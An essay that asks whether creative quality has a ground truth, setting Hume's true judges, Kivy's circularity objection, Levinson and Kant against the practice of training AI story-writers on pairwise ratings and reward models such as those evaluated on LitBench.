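# Standards of taste and whether creative quality has any ground truth

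## What it would mean for creative quality to have a ground truth

A standard of taste is whatever would make one judgment about a work of art more correct than another. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote the best-known essay on the subject in 1757, and argued that the standard is the joint verdict of well-qualified critics. Others have located it in the public at large or in the works themselves. Many people think no such standard exists and that readers simply like different books.

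The question arises in practice when a company trains an AI model to write stories, because the company has to judge many thousands of times which of the model's stories are better. Researchers use the term *ground truth* for the fact these judgements, or labels, are supposed to match. When someone labels a medical scan as showing a tumour, the ground truth is whether the patient really had one. If stories have a ground truth, the people who label them can be right or wrong, and the company should look for people who get it right. If not, it would be useful to know what the labels record instead.

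### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The process usually starts with a rater, either a person or another AI model, who reads two outputs written for the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such picks and fit a reward model to them. This separate model gives each output a numerical score, and it is trained to score picked outputs higher than rejected ones. The generator (the model that does the writing) then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People don't read most of the scored outputs, so training pushes the generator toward whatever the original picks had in common.

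Raters compare pairs because marks out of ten are hard to interpret. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, a system for training models to write both long and short pieces, point out that a score of eight means little without a fixed reference. To get from pairs back to a number for each output, engineers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

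P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of output A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' picks as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen output scores far higher, 0.69 when the scores tie, and larger when the rejected output scores higher.

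The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula treats every item as having a hidden strength, which raters' picks reflect with some noise. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that it doesn't matter who is judging.

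So the formula assumes a single scale of quality without testing whether one exists. Suppose half of all readers always prefer a funny story A, and the other half always prefer a sad story B. The picks split evenly and the fit returns r(A) = r(B), the same result as if every reader found the stories equally good and chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that when raters differ, pairwise picks alone cannot recover who prefers what. A single scale also can't represent preferences that form a cycle. A reader might prefer A to B for the plot, B to C for the prose and C to A for the jokes, and no three scores can match all of those preferences.

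It is less clear how badly the one-score assumption fails in practice. The best data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the assumption on those votes and found that it fails. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry scores separately for each of 115 active users. The average correlation between a user's ranking of the chatbots and the pooled ranking was only 0.04. With Elo ratings, a related method from chess, it was 0.43. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes, so much of the variation must be noise, and the gap between the two correlations suggests that 25 votes are too few to estimate a user's ranking reliably. The users were also judging chatbots on all sorts of tasks rather than stories specifically.

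Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale has no zero. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device. A reward model fitted to a thousand bad stories will rank them, but its scores won't show that they are all bad.

### A proof and a story

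A mathematical proof can be checked without a rater. If it's written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean tests every step against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone likes it. The check is also hard to pass by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that a correct solution to a mathematics problem rarely turns up by chance, because there are so many possible wrong ones, whereas a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can pick the right label for a bad reason; random guessing would be right half the time.

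No program can check the quality of a story the way Lean checks a proof. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on creative writing, goes further and concedes that the "true" order of quality among creative outputs is not always well-defined. A laboratory that uses a model as the rater therefore has to ask whose taste the model is applying, a question raised in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026).

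The contrast is not quite that clean, because a proof checker settles whether a proof is valid, not whether it is good. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered real-world verdicts on 2.8 million texts, from merged computer code to upvoted jokes, and measured how well different kinds of test could predict them. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, automatic correctness checks hardly predicted which answers were accepted, with at most a 55% chance of ranking an accepted answer above an unaccepted one. Criteria in ordinary words, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, reached 65 to 66%. Mathematicians have taste too, but they also have a more basic question, whether the proof is valid, that a machine can settle. A program can count a story's words or test a poem's rhyme scheme, but hardly anyone would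 say that passing such tests makes a work good.

### Three things "ground truth" could mean

Someone who says that story A really is better than story B might mean that this is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. In that case, every reader who ever lived could prefer B and be wrong, just as a valid proof stays valid even if everyone misreads it.

A more modest claim is that creative quality is whatever certain judges decide it is under stated conditions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a data set that closely fits this meaning. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common scoring guide, then scored pieces from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair of pieces stayed in the data only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point. "Better"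 here can mean "better according to these people, after this training". On that reading, a single evaluator can still be wrong, through tiredness or haste, but the group as a whole cannot, because its judgment defines which piece is better. The standard therefore depends entirely on the choice of judges and conditions. Because the filter removes pairs on which the evaluators split, the finished data set also cannot show how often there was no agreed answer.

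There may be no fact about creative quality beyond each judge's own response. A complete list of who prefers which story would then leave nothing out. A rating could be careless or insincere, but it couldn't be mistaken about how good the story is. An average of ratings would describe only the population of judges.

Anyone who thinks creative quality has a ground truth needs to explain what determines it. There are three main candidates: the responses of ideal judges, which was Hume's answer, the responses of actual audiences, and properties of the work itself. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) takes the third view for creative writing. It treats votes and rubrics (lists of separately scored criteria) as indirect proxies for quality, which it locates in the structure of the text's sequence of symbols. Of the three views, only this one makes quality independent of judges.

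Evidence of quality is distinct from quality itself, just as a thermometer reading is distinct from a fever. Someone who thinks quality lies in the text can still use readers' votes as evidence of what the text is like, and someone who thinks the audience decides can still ask a literary critic to predict the audience's response. People with opposite theories may therefore use the same data, but they resolve conflicts in it differently. If critics admire a novel that bores the public, someone who thinks actual audiences decide can go by the public's response. Someone who defers to ideal judges has to ask whether the critics were well qualified and free of prejudice, and someone who thinks quality lies in the text's properties has to go back to the novel.

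### Liking, aesthetic value and artistic value

The word "better" is unclear, since a rater who uses it might be reporting at least three different things. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, a set of sculptures from 1964, show the differences. They look almost exactly like the cartons in which supermarkets received Brillo soap pads. A visitor may like them because they bring back a grandmother's kitchen, and that liking is a fact about the visitor. Aesthetic value is how good something is to experience for its look, sound, form or expression. If it depends on looks alone, Warhol's box and the supermarket's carton must have nearly the same amount. Artistic value is how good something is as a work of art, which may include its originality and what the artist achieved. Warhol's box may have a great deal of it, but the carton has none because it isn't a work of art. The American philosopher Arthur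 Danto concluded that a work's value cannot come from its form alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) recounts.

Not everyone accepts the last distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* describes a dispute between Dominic Lopes, who argues that the only value a work has as art is aesthetic value, and Louise Hanson, who holds that "artistic value" just means how good a thing is as art, with aesthetic, moral and intellectual merits all contributing. Raters face a difficulty whichever of them is right. Someone who enjoyed a derivative thriller and struggled with a strange, original story could pick either one as "better" and be following the instructions, and the reward model has to fit both kinds of pick with one number.

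### What accuracy measures when the label is a vote

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the data set that many later projects use to test judges of fiction. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The data set pairs stories written for the same premise and labels the one with more upvotes as the winner. It has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

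Raw votes would have been poor labels, so the researchers spent most of their effort cleaning them. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals were close. Earlier stories have longer to gather votes, so they kept a pair only when the winner was posted later. Winners were also longer than losers in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A small reward model trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at only 65% on the test set, and one trained without the length correction mostly scored the longer story higher.

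On the cleaned data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, was the best untrained judge, agreeing with the vote on 73% of test pairs. Reward models trained on the LitBench pairs reached 78%. Wei and colleagues have since reported 80.7%.

The paper's 78% "accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the story with more upvotes, so it measures how well the model predicts votes. In three of the six prompts they tried on untrained judges, Fein and colleagues asked which story would get more upvotes, not which was better. The researchers made the pairs from vote totals after the voting, so a label doesn't record a voter's comparison, and a voter may have read only one of the two stories.

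What we can conclude about quality from the 78% therefore depends on which candidate is right. If actual audiences constitute quality, and the users of r/WritingPrompts are the relevant audience, the model picks the better response in roughly 78% of pairs. If ideal judges constitute quality, we would also need to know how often they would agree with the vote, and nobody knows that. If they agreed with it in 70% of pairs, and the reward model's errors were unrelated to the voters' errors, the model would agree with the ideal judges on 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30, or about 61% of pairs. If there is no fact about quality beyond each reader's response, the 78% shows only that the model predicts a crowd's votes fairly well.

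The figure counts against the idea that taste is noise, since nobody could predict noise with 78% accuracy. But some of what makes votes predictable has little to do with the writing. Spangher and colleagues studied upvotes on the same forum and corrected for features that reflect a story's context or selection rather than its quality. After the correction, their trained model's chance of ranking a more popular story above a less popular one fell from 79% towards 73%. It is encouraging that most of the signal remained, but a shared pattern in what readers upvote is not yet a standard of quality.

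Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on new stories with new readers. OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst of each batch, and crowd-workers compared the two. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. The researchers take this to confirm that the model's preferences carry over to new stories, but the confirmation is fairly weak, given that these were the extremes of 64. They also acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the benchmark reflects the consensus of those groups. Their claim is therefore about certain judges under certain conditions, and it is reasonable. Wei and colleagues drop that qualification when they describe the LitBench preferences as "expert-annotated".

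*Rewarding Creativity*, a January 2026 paper by Li, Lei and colleagues from the Chinese company Alibaba, contains the same tension. Its introduction calls the concept of a singular "ground truth" meaningless in creative writing. A few pages later, the equation for training the reward model gives a reward of +1 when the model's verdict matches "the ground truth" and −1 when it doesn't. The abstract reports 68% alignment with human creativity judgments, because the model scored 68.3% on 500 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had labelled. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 62.0% on the same pairs, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scored 54.1%.

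This need not be a contradiction. One can deny that there is a judge-independent fact about which continuation is better and still train a model to match the verdicts of chosen screenwriters. Li and colleagues come close to saying this in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that the reward model reflects the particular annotators involved. But "human creativity judgments" covers much more than the picks of these screenwriters, and some of the judgments weren't human. To get more labels cheaply, Li and colleagues added pairs on which several commercial AI models had agreed regardless of which story came first, so "the ground truth" for those pairs was the models' shared verdict.

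Bradley–Terry models agreed with Reddit votes 78% of the time and with screenwriters 54.1% of the time. The two projects used different base models and training data, so this isn't a clean comparison, but neither percentage means much unless we know who the judges were and why their verdict should count. For the same reason, scores of 78% and 68% don't show that the LitBench reward models have better taste.

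## Hume's true judges and the problem of finding them

### Two beliefs about taste

Anyone who thinks ideal judges determine which works are good has to explain who those judges are. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume developed his description of them from two common beliefs that seem to contradict each other.

One is that taste is a matter of feeling, and feelings can't be mistaken. A thousand people can feel differently about a poem without any of them being wrong, because a feeling doesn't describe anything outside itself. Opinions about the height of a mountain do describe something outside themselves, so if a thousand of them differ, at most one is right. On this view beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, and looking for a thing's real beauty is as pointless as looking for its real sweetness.

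The other belief is that some comparisons are absurd. John Ogilby was a seventeenth-century poet and translator whom hardly anyone reads today. Hume thought that ranking him level with John Milton was like saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He noticed that people insist on the equality of tastes when two works are close in quality and forget it when the gap is large. He found it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now much better known than anything Addison wrote. A gap that seems obvious to one generation of educated readers can evidently close or reverse.

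Hume tried to keep both beliefs. Beauty is a feeling, but he thought human minds are alike enough that certain qualities tend to produce that feeling in anyone whose faculties are working properly. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a reader can be similarly unfit to judge a poem. Hume's evidence for this shared nature is what philosophers now call the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London, despite all the changes of religion, government and language. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable, but Hume didn't expect such a reputation to last or to hold up in other countries.

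Hume thought people disagree so much despite sharing these principles because most readers are too hasty, inexperienced or biased for the principles to work on them properly. So he looked for the few who aren't.

### The five marks

Of the marks of a true judge, Hume spent longest on delicacy of taste, which he explained with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, says that two of his kinsmen once judged a large cask of wine that was supposed to be excellent. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other called it good but noticed a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but the empty cask turned out to have an old key at the bottom, with a leather thong tied to it.

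Someone with delicate taste, then, notices every ingredient of a work, even when it is faint and mixed with others. Hume added that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had ever emptied the cask. Finding the key only made it possible to convince the bystanders. Most of the trouble with Hume's theory concerns proving that someone has good taste, which is different from having it.

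A true judge also needs practice, which means long experience of one kind of art and more than one reading of the work being judged. Hume thought that a first reading is too hurried to be reliable, and that showy writing often pleases at first but soon grows dull. Comparison means knowing enough other works to rank a new one, since someone who has heard only crude ballads will admire a crude ballad. To be free of prejudice, critics have to forget their friendship or rivalry with the author and put themselves in the position of the intended audience. Finally, a judge needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that only delicacy belongs to taste proper, that practice and comparison improve it, and that good sense and freedom from prejudice are general intellectual virtues that help taste to work.

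Hume's standard is the joint verdict of critics who have all five marks, "wherever they are to be found". He admitted that such critics are rare and called the question of how to tell them from pretenders "embarrassing", but he answered that it is at least a question of fact. People can use evidence to argue about whether a critic is experienced or biased, even if they can't do so about whether a poem is beautiful. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*, the philosopher Roger Scruton saw a Copernican revolution here, because Hume turned attention from the properties of works to traits of judges that anyone can check. This appeals to a company that hires raters, because it can find out how much someone has read.

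Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant his true judges to be real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that James Shelley and Timothy Costelloe read them as perfect evaluators who never disagree, while Stephanie Ross, Paul Guyer and others dispute this. Hume did write that people of delicate taste are easy to pick out in society, which suggests he meant real people. If the judges are only ideals, no rater is one, and a company can at best find a rater whose verdicts come close to theirs.

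### Differences that are nobody's fault

Even true judges will disagree about some things, and Hume described two kinds of disagreement in which neither side is at fault. One comes from temperament. A reader may love Ovid's love poetry at twenty, Horace's reflections on life at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy, and Hume thought no standard could decide between them. He did think a critic who condemns every kind but one is making a mistake. If half of all readers prefer a funny story and half prefer a sad one, on Hume's view there may be no correct answer for a rater to give.

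The other kind of difference comes from era and country. Readers in Hume's time found it strange that Homer's princesses fetch water and his kings cook their own dinners. A learned reader can allow for such customs, but Hume doubted that an ordinary audience ever could, and he thought this was why comedies do less well outside their own time and country.

Hume did not extend the same tolerance to morals. He thought that portraying cruelty without disapproval was a real flaw in a poem, however normal the cruelty was at the time, and he found such flaws even in Homer. He also thought religious bigotry had disfigured two fine French tragedies that Paris audiences applauded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search for a standard has turned into the problem of deciding which disagreements are blameless. Hume gave examples of blameless and blameworthy disagreements but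 no general method for telling them apart, so it's unclear how we would know that the Parisians were prejudiced and he wasn't. Similarly, a rater's dislike of a story from another culture could count either as a bias to train away or as an innocent preference.

### Kivy's circle

Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle since at least 1938. The philosopher Peter Kivy gave the accusation its standard form in 1967, in three steps that Windsor quotes:

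1. Good works of art are the works that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are critics who have the five marks.
3. Critics who have the five marks are critics who approve good works of art.

If we can only tell whether critics have the marks by seeing whether they like good works, then we have to know which works are good before we can find the critics, and by then we no longer need them. A company would have the same problem if it chose raters because they agreed with its existing labels, and trusted those labels because similar raters had produced them.

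Kivy's own reply was that the third step is only partly true. We can find out whether people reason well, or have a grudge against an author, without knowing anything about the quality of the author's books. Kivy conceded that practice and comparison depend on already knowing some good works, but Windsor thinks even this concedes too much. A critic who had studied only masterpieces wouldn't know how severely to judge a bad novel, so Hume needs critics who know many works of all qualities, and we can establish that by counting the works they know.

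Delicacy is harder to identify. Kivy suggested inferring it from what Hume called delicacy of passion, a tendency to feel the good and bad events of life very strongly, since people with sensitive emotions would probably have sensitive taste as well. Windsor objects that Hume advised people with delicate passions to cultivate a delicate taste as compensation for their sorrows, and they would hardly need that advice if they already had one. The two capacities also seem different. Someone deeply hurt by an insult reacts strongly to something obvious, whereas a delicate critic notices something faint. Windsor is surely right about this, since many people who cry easily read carelessly.

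Jeffrey Wieand defended Hume in another way. Even if we can't identify the true judges without first knowing which works are good, he argued, true judges may still exist, and their verdicts may still make some works better than others. Wieand is right, but his point doesn't help much, because it leaves us with a standard that nobody can use, as he acknowledged. Windsor adds that it also leaves us with no reason to believe in the standard.

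One can also deny that the first step is a definition. McGorrigan (2015), in *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art*, holds that a critic in ideal circumstances detects a work's aesthetic value rather than creating it. (A later section discusses whether quality depends on responses, as colour may.) The critic's approval is then evidence of quality, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, and this isn't circular. But checking that the critic is reliable requires another way of identifying quality, just as testing a thermometer requires another way of finding out who has a fever.

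Kivy also saw a danger of infinite regress. When we say that a critic has good sense, we praise the critic as well as describe them. Two people might agree about exactly how a critic thinks but disagree about whether it is good sense, and they would then need a further standard to settle that. Windsor replies that good sense and freedom from prejudice show up in how well someone deals with matters of fact, so we can check them without consulting anyone's feelings. This reply seems fair for the general virtues, but it leaves delicacy without a test.

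### From the test of time to delicate taste

Windsor's solution is to start from the works that have lasted. Historians can establish that people in many countries and centuries have admired Homer without knowing who the true judges are. From such works we can draw general rules about which qualities please and displease people, though whether anyone can write down rules that hold across works is a separate question. We then look for critics who notice small amounts of these qualities that other people miss, and who can convince their opponents by appealing to a rule the opponents already accept. Those critics have delicate taste. If they also have the other four marks of a true judge, we can ask them about works that are too new for time to have tested.

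Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about which of two Caravaggio paintings is better. One prefers *The Supper at Emmaus*. The other points out that a disciple in it has stretched out his arms, and that the hand further from the viewer is too large. The first visitor hadn't noticed this and has to admit it. If the same thing happens with painting after painting, the first visitor should conclude that the other has the more delicate taste.

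Windsor argues that we can't identify true judges by their love of the masterpieces, because nearly everyone approves of those works. In Hume's wine story, too, everyone agreed that the wine was good, and the kinsmen stood out because they noticed its slight faults. Rules can't replace the critics either, because each rule covers only one merit or fault. Knowing that a painted hand is too large tells us little about how good the painting is overall.

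Windsor grants that a rule gives only provisional evidence, since unnatural proportions may be a fault in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one. The evidence in the gallery example may be even weaker, because Hume wrote of the Italian poet Ariosto that if the supposed faults in his poems pleased readers, they couldn't be faults. So the first visitor could reply that the large hand helps make the gesture so striking. The painting has been greatly admired with the hand as it is, which on Hume's principles counts in the visitor's favour.

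The larger doubt is whether lasting fame tracks quality. Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, so applying the test of time in 1850 would have led to the wrong verdict on him. Windsor also mentions Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose glowing cottages are hugely popular but dismissed by critics. For now, it is only a reasonable guess that in another two centuries Caravaggio will still be admired and Kinkade forgotten.

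Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, deals with cases like Caravaggio's by treating lasting admiration as evidence that a work is excellent, but not treating a lack of it as evidence that the work is poor. Some works were lost or destroyed, and critics have undervalued others because of the artist's sex, race or class. This approach is sensible, but it makes rules harder to extract. Suppose that nearly all the epics we still admire begin by calling on a muse. We can't conclude that readers like this unless we know how the forgotten epics began, and whether people forgot them because they were worse.

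Critics are also hard to keep out of the test. Historians often blame the decline of Caravaggio's reputation on attacks by Giovanni Baglione, a rival painter who wrote a biography of him, and credit its recovery to the Italian critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who first praises a work, provided that the praise becomes general and lasts. Hume described people of fine taste gradually converting everyone else. But Robson's version of the test counts the endorsements of "suitable critics" from different periods, and deliberately leaves open what makes a critic suitable. If a suitable critic must have delicate taste, the test runs into Kivy's circle again. Counting everyone who ever admired a work avoids the circle, but the result then also reflects whatever kept the work in front of people, such as school syllabuses, since people may come to like what they see often.

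*Does "Great" Art Exist?* (Zahrádka, 2014) describes theorists who go further and infer objective value from the existence of a canon. They argue that fashions fade while certain works survive, so there must be a natural connection between the features of those works and our response to them. This inference is too quick, because survival has other explanations. Many scholars thought for decades that Hume's reasoning was circular, but Windsor has shown that it needn't be. Its starting point may still be unsound, and Windsor claims only that doubts about the test of time are less serious than an elementary fallacy would be.

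### Why these marks and not others?

Even if we can tell who has the five marks, we still need a reason to think that these are the marks of a good judge. Nick Zangwill argued that nobody could know this without already understanding what makes one aesthetic judgment better than another. Hume's reason was that everyone values such a character, but Windsor doubts that this agreement is universal.

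Hume's list of the qualities a critic needs may be incomplete. Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued that a critic sometimes also needs courage to champion a work against the prejudices of the day. Some of the qualities on the list may be unnecessary for some kinds of art. Good sense isn't obviously an advantage in judging dance music that people appreciate best when they are intoxicated. Clement Greenberg, one of the most famous art critics of the twentieth century, made a point of not studying a painting at length before giving a verdict. The best judge of a work might well be someone who shares its author's outlook and enjoys that kind of work, although Hume wanted critics to forget their own circumstances as far as possible.

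Windsor therefore suggests replacing the single set of principles for all human beings with many "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and its own qualities that make someone a good critic. Experienced horror readers would set the standard for horror, and a specialist in sonnets would have no special authority there. This fits how people choose reviewers and Hume's remark that practice improves taste in a particular art, since we don't expect an expert on epic poetry to be a good judge of buildings.

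It is hard to say what counts as a world. Kinkade's buyers also share a taste, and many of them have seen many of his paintings. If they form a world, his paintings are good by its standard, and the art critics who dismiss them are outsiders. The users of a story forum could make the same claim about the stories they upvote. Windsor only sketches the idea, and anyone developing it would have to either rule out such cases or accept them.

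### Levinson's real problem

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that the real problem with Hume's theory is why anyone else should care what the ideal critics enjoy, rather than the theory's circularity. This problem would remain even if we had found the critics and knew exactly what they enjoy. If you already enjoy Kinkade, their preference for Caravaggio seems to be just a fact about them.

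In Levinson's view, as Riggle (2013) summarises it in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate the masterworks that have stood the test of time, and a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give these critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. The argument for caring about their opinion goes roughly as follows. Masterworks have appealed to people across great differences of period and culture, so they probably have an unusual power to reward attention. People who can fully appreciate them know what that power is like, and they know lesser works too. If they find a work especially rewarding, it probably has more to give than the works you enjoy now. If you want rewarding experiences at all, you have a reason to want the better ones, and so to learn to respond as the critics do.

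The argument resembles John Stuart Mill's case for higher pleasures, which also relied on the preferences of people who had tried both kinds. It gives outsiders a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's status. But better taste has drawbacks. Sancho's kinsmen presumably enjoyed the wine less than the people who laughed at them. Hume admitted that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance, and that inferior work is painful to someone used to the best. Still, he was sure that a delicate taste for wit and beauty is always worth having, because it is the source of the finest pleasures. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is partly an empirical question, and the critics aren't neutral, since people who have spent ten years learning to love difficult music have some motive to say it was worth it.

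The reason also applies only as far as a person is able and willing to learn. A tired reader who wants a thriller tonight won't have a more rewarding evening with a masterpiece that takes months of preparation. Levinson's argument can show that the masterpiece has more to offer in the long run, but not that someone writing for that reader tonight should aim to please the ideal critics.

### Would perfect critics all be alike?

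If everyone took Levinson's advice, they would all end up with the same taste. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas described a world where we all find beauty in the same places as a nightmare. Levinson took the worry seriously because he thought a person's aesthetic preferences are part of who they are. He called the whole set of these preferences an aesthetic personality. He offered three reasons why perfect critics could still have different aesthetic personalities, but Riggle found none of the reasons convincing.

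Levinson pointed out that critics reach perfection by different routes. One used to love certain bad novels, and another certain bad songs. Riggle replies that everybody's history is unique, but Levinson defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, and a different past doesn't give two critics different preferences now.

Levinson relied more on the idea that many works are about equally good, so perfect critics could agree about their value and still have different favourites. One might want to look at Warhol and another at Robert Motherwell. Riggle asks what sort of preference this is. If it affects the critics' judgment of value, they should all share it. If it doesn't, Levinson has to explain why it belongs to an aesthetic personality and isn't just a passing mood. Hume's blameless differences may help here, as Riggle mentions in a note. A preference for Ovid over Tacitus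 can be deep and last for years without being a judgment that Ovid is better. This seems to be the most promising of Levinson's replies, although he would have to change his definition to make full use of it.

Levinson also suggested that two critics with identical preferences would experience the same works differently because they have different memories. Riggle objects that experiences aren't preferences either. And if the critics agree about every work in every art form, their experiences are probably similar too, because those experiences are their reasons for agreeing. We can imagine their inner experiences differing greatly anyway, but nobody would ever notice the difference.

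In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) goes on to doubt that uniqueness is worth defending. Someone deciding whether to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas or Brahms's would be strange to pick Brahms just because the only other person with the same taste had picked Schubert. Riggle thinks people fear losing the works they love, rather than losing their uniqueness. An ordinary music fan called Oliver might not mind that thousands of others share his devotion to Radiohead and Proust, but he would mind if self-improvement ended it. Such love is also selective. It's hard to picture one person who loves Proust, death metal and bubblegum pop as much as their most devoted admirers do, yet a critic who loved nothing would miss part of what art offers.

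This counts against treating the ideal critic as a model for how to live. It is a much weaker objection to Hume, who never said that everyone should become a true judge. Riggle allows that a critic who loves everything lovable within a single genre may be a promising standard of artistic merit. Oliver can accept that such a critic is right about which of two albums is better and still keep playing the worse one.

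### A key for choosing raters

The wine story suggests a practical way to choose raters. The key worked as a test because it was in the cask whether or not anyone tasted it. Some faults in writing are also there whether or not a reader notices them, and anyone can confirm them by going back to the text. For example, a character might lose his left hand in the first chapter and clap with both hands in the third, or a letter might describe a battle that took place a week after the letter's date.

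A company could plant one fault of this kind in each of twenty stories, show candidates both the original and the altered version, and ask which one contains the fault. Someone who guessed every time would have about a 2% chance of getting at least fifteen right. Among a thousand guessers, about twenty would pass, so the company should also ask candidates where the fault is. It should include some stories with no planted fault too, because otherwise candidates could find the faults by objecting to many sentences.

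The story also supports using more than one rater, since each kinsman missed what the other tasted. If two raters each notice 70% of faults, and miss faults independently of each other, together they will notice 91%.

A candidate who did well would have shown careful attention, which is useful when raters are paid by the item and tempted to skim, but attention is only part of what Hume meant by delicacy. Windsor observes that the key proved there was iron in the wine, not that iron makes wine worse. Hardly anyone would dispute that it does, but in a novel the impossible applause might be a clue that the narrator is lying. The test doesn't measure whether a rater would be able to tell such a clue from a mistake. A program that compared dates and counted hands might pass it without being able to tell a moving ending from a flat one.

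Noticing a fault also doesn't tell anyone how much it matters. Hume complained that Ariosto's stories are incoherent and that he keeps interrupting them, but still found him charming. Two raters could spot every one of Ariosto's faults and disagree completely about whether to recommend him. Hume considered this a blameless difference of temperament. Some readers are very sensitive to blemishes, while others will pardon twenty absurdities for one fine stroke. A company that hired only the best fault-finders would probably get too many readers of the first sort, and a reward model trained on their picks might then teach the generator to write stories that have no faults but little merit.

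To balance this, the company could test whether raters notice merits by taking passages from works that have lasted, replacing the best lines with duller ones, and seeing who prefers the originals. But a well-read candidate might recognise the original. And there is no physical evidence that a line is beautiful, like the key at the bottom of the cask in Hume's example, so the company would be relying on the test of time to decide which answers are correct.

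## Kant on judgments that claim everyone's agreement without proof

### Wine and poems

Hume used a story about wine to explain good taste in poetry. In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant instead contrasted liking a wine with judging a poem. Someone who says that Canary wine is pleasant doesn't mind if a friend changes this to "pleasant to me". The colour violet looks soft and lovely to one person and dead to another, and some people like wind instruments where others like strings. Kant called such things agreeable, and thought it foolish to tell anyone they were wrong about them.

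Kant thought it would be laughable to defend a poem as "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls a poem beautiful claims to speak for everyone. We expect others to agree, and we say they lack taste if they don't, yet we can't prove them wrong. Kant wanted to explain how someone who judges only by their own feeling could have any right to everyone's agreement.

Kant did not separate the pleasant from the beautiful by how much people agree. He noticed that people often agree widely about what is pleasant and often reject each other's judgments of beauty. A host who can please every guest at the table has taste of a sort, but it consists of rules of thumb about what guests usually enjoy. Kant counted entertaining stories told at dinner among the merely pleasant arts, along with background music. A reward model that picks the more upvoted story in 78% of pairs may likewise have learned only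 what readers usually enjoy. That could be enough for a company that only wants to entertain people, and votes would then be the right thing to count. Kant's theory matters if the company wants "better" to mean more than "more widely enjoyed".

### The pleasure of merely looking

If someone asks whether you find a palace beautiful, you might reply that you dislike things built to be stared at, that rulers shouldn't waste people's labour on palaces, or that on a desert island you wouldn't wish for one if you had a comfortable hut. Kant would accept all of these replies but say that they don't answer the question. They are about whether you want the palace to exist, and Kant called pleasure in a thing's existence an interest. To judge the palace's beauty, you have to ask whether you enjoy merely contemplating it. Such pleasure is disinterested, meaning free of interest in Kant's sense rather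 than bored.

Kant ruled out only an interest that produces the judgment of beauty, as when someone finds a painting beautiful because they own it. He allowed an interest to follow from the judgment, such as wanting to save a painting because it is beautiful. His view therefore allows for the fact, raised by critics as an objection, that people care whether beautiful things survive.

Kant inferred that a disinterested judgment holds for everyone. He thought that once people have set aside their own desires, they can find nothing private to explain their pleasure, so they must suppose that its cause is something everyone shares. This does not follow, because a person's pleasure in a melody might come from a quirk of hearing or a forgotten childhood association, even if no desire is involved. Kant needed a further argument that the cause is common to all, and he later tried to give one.

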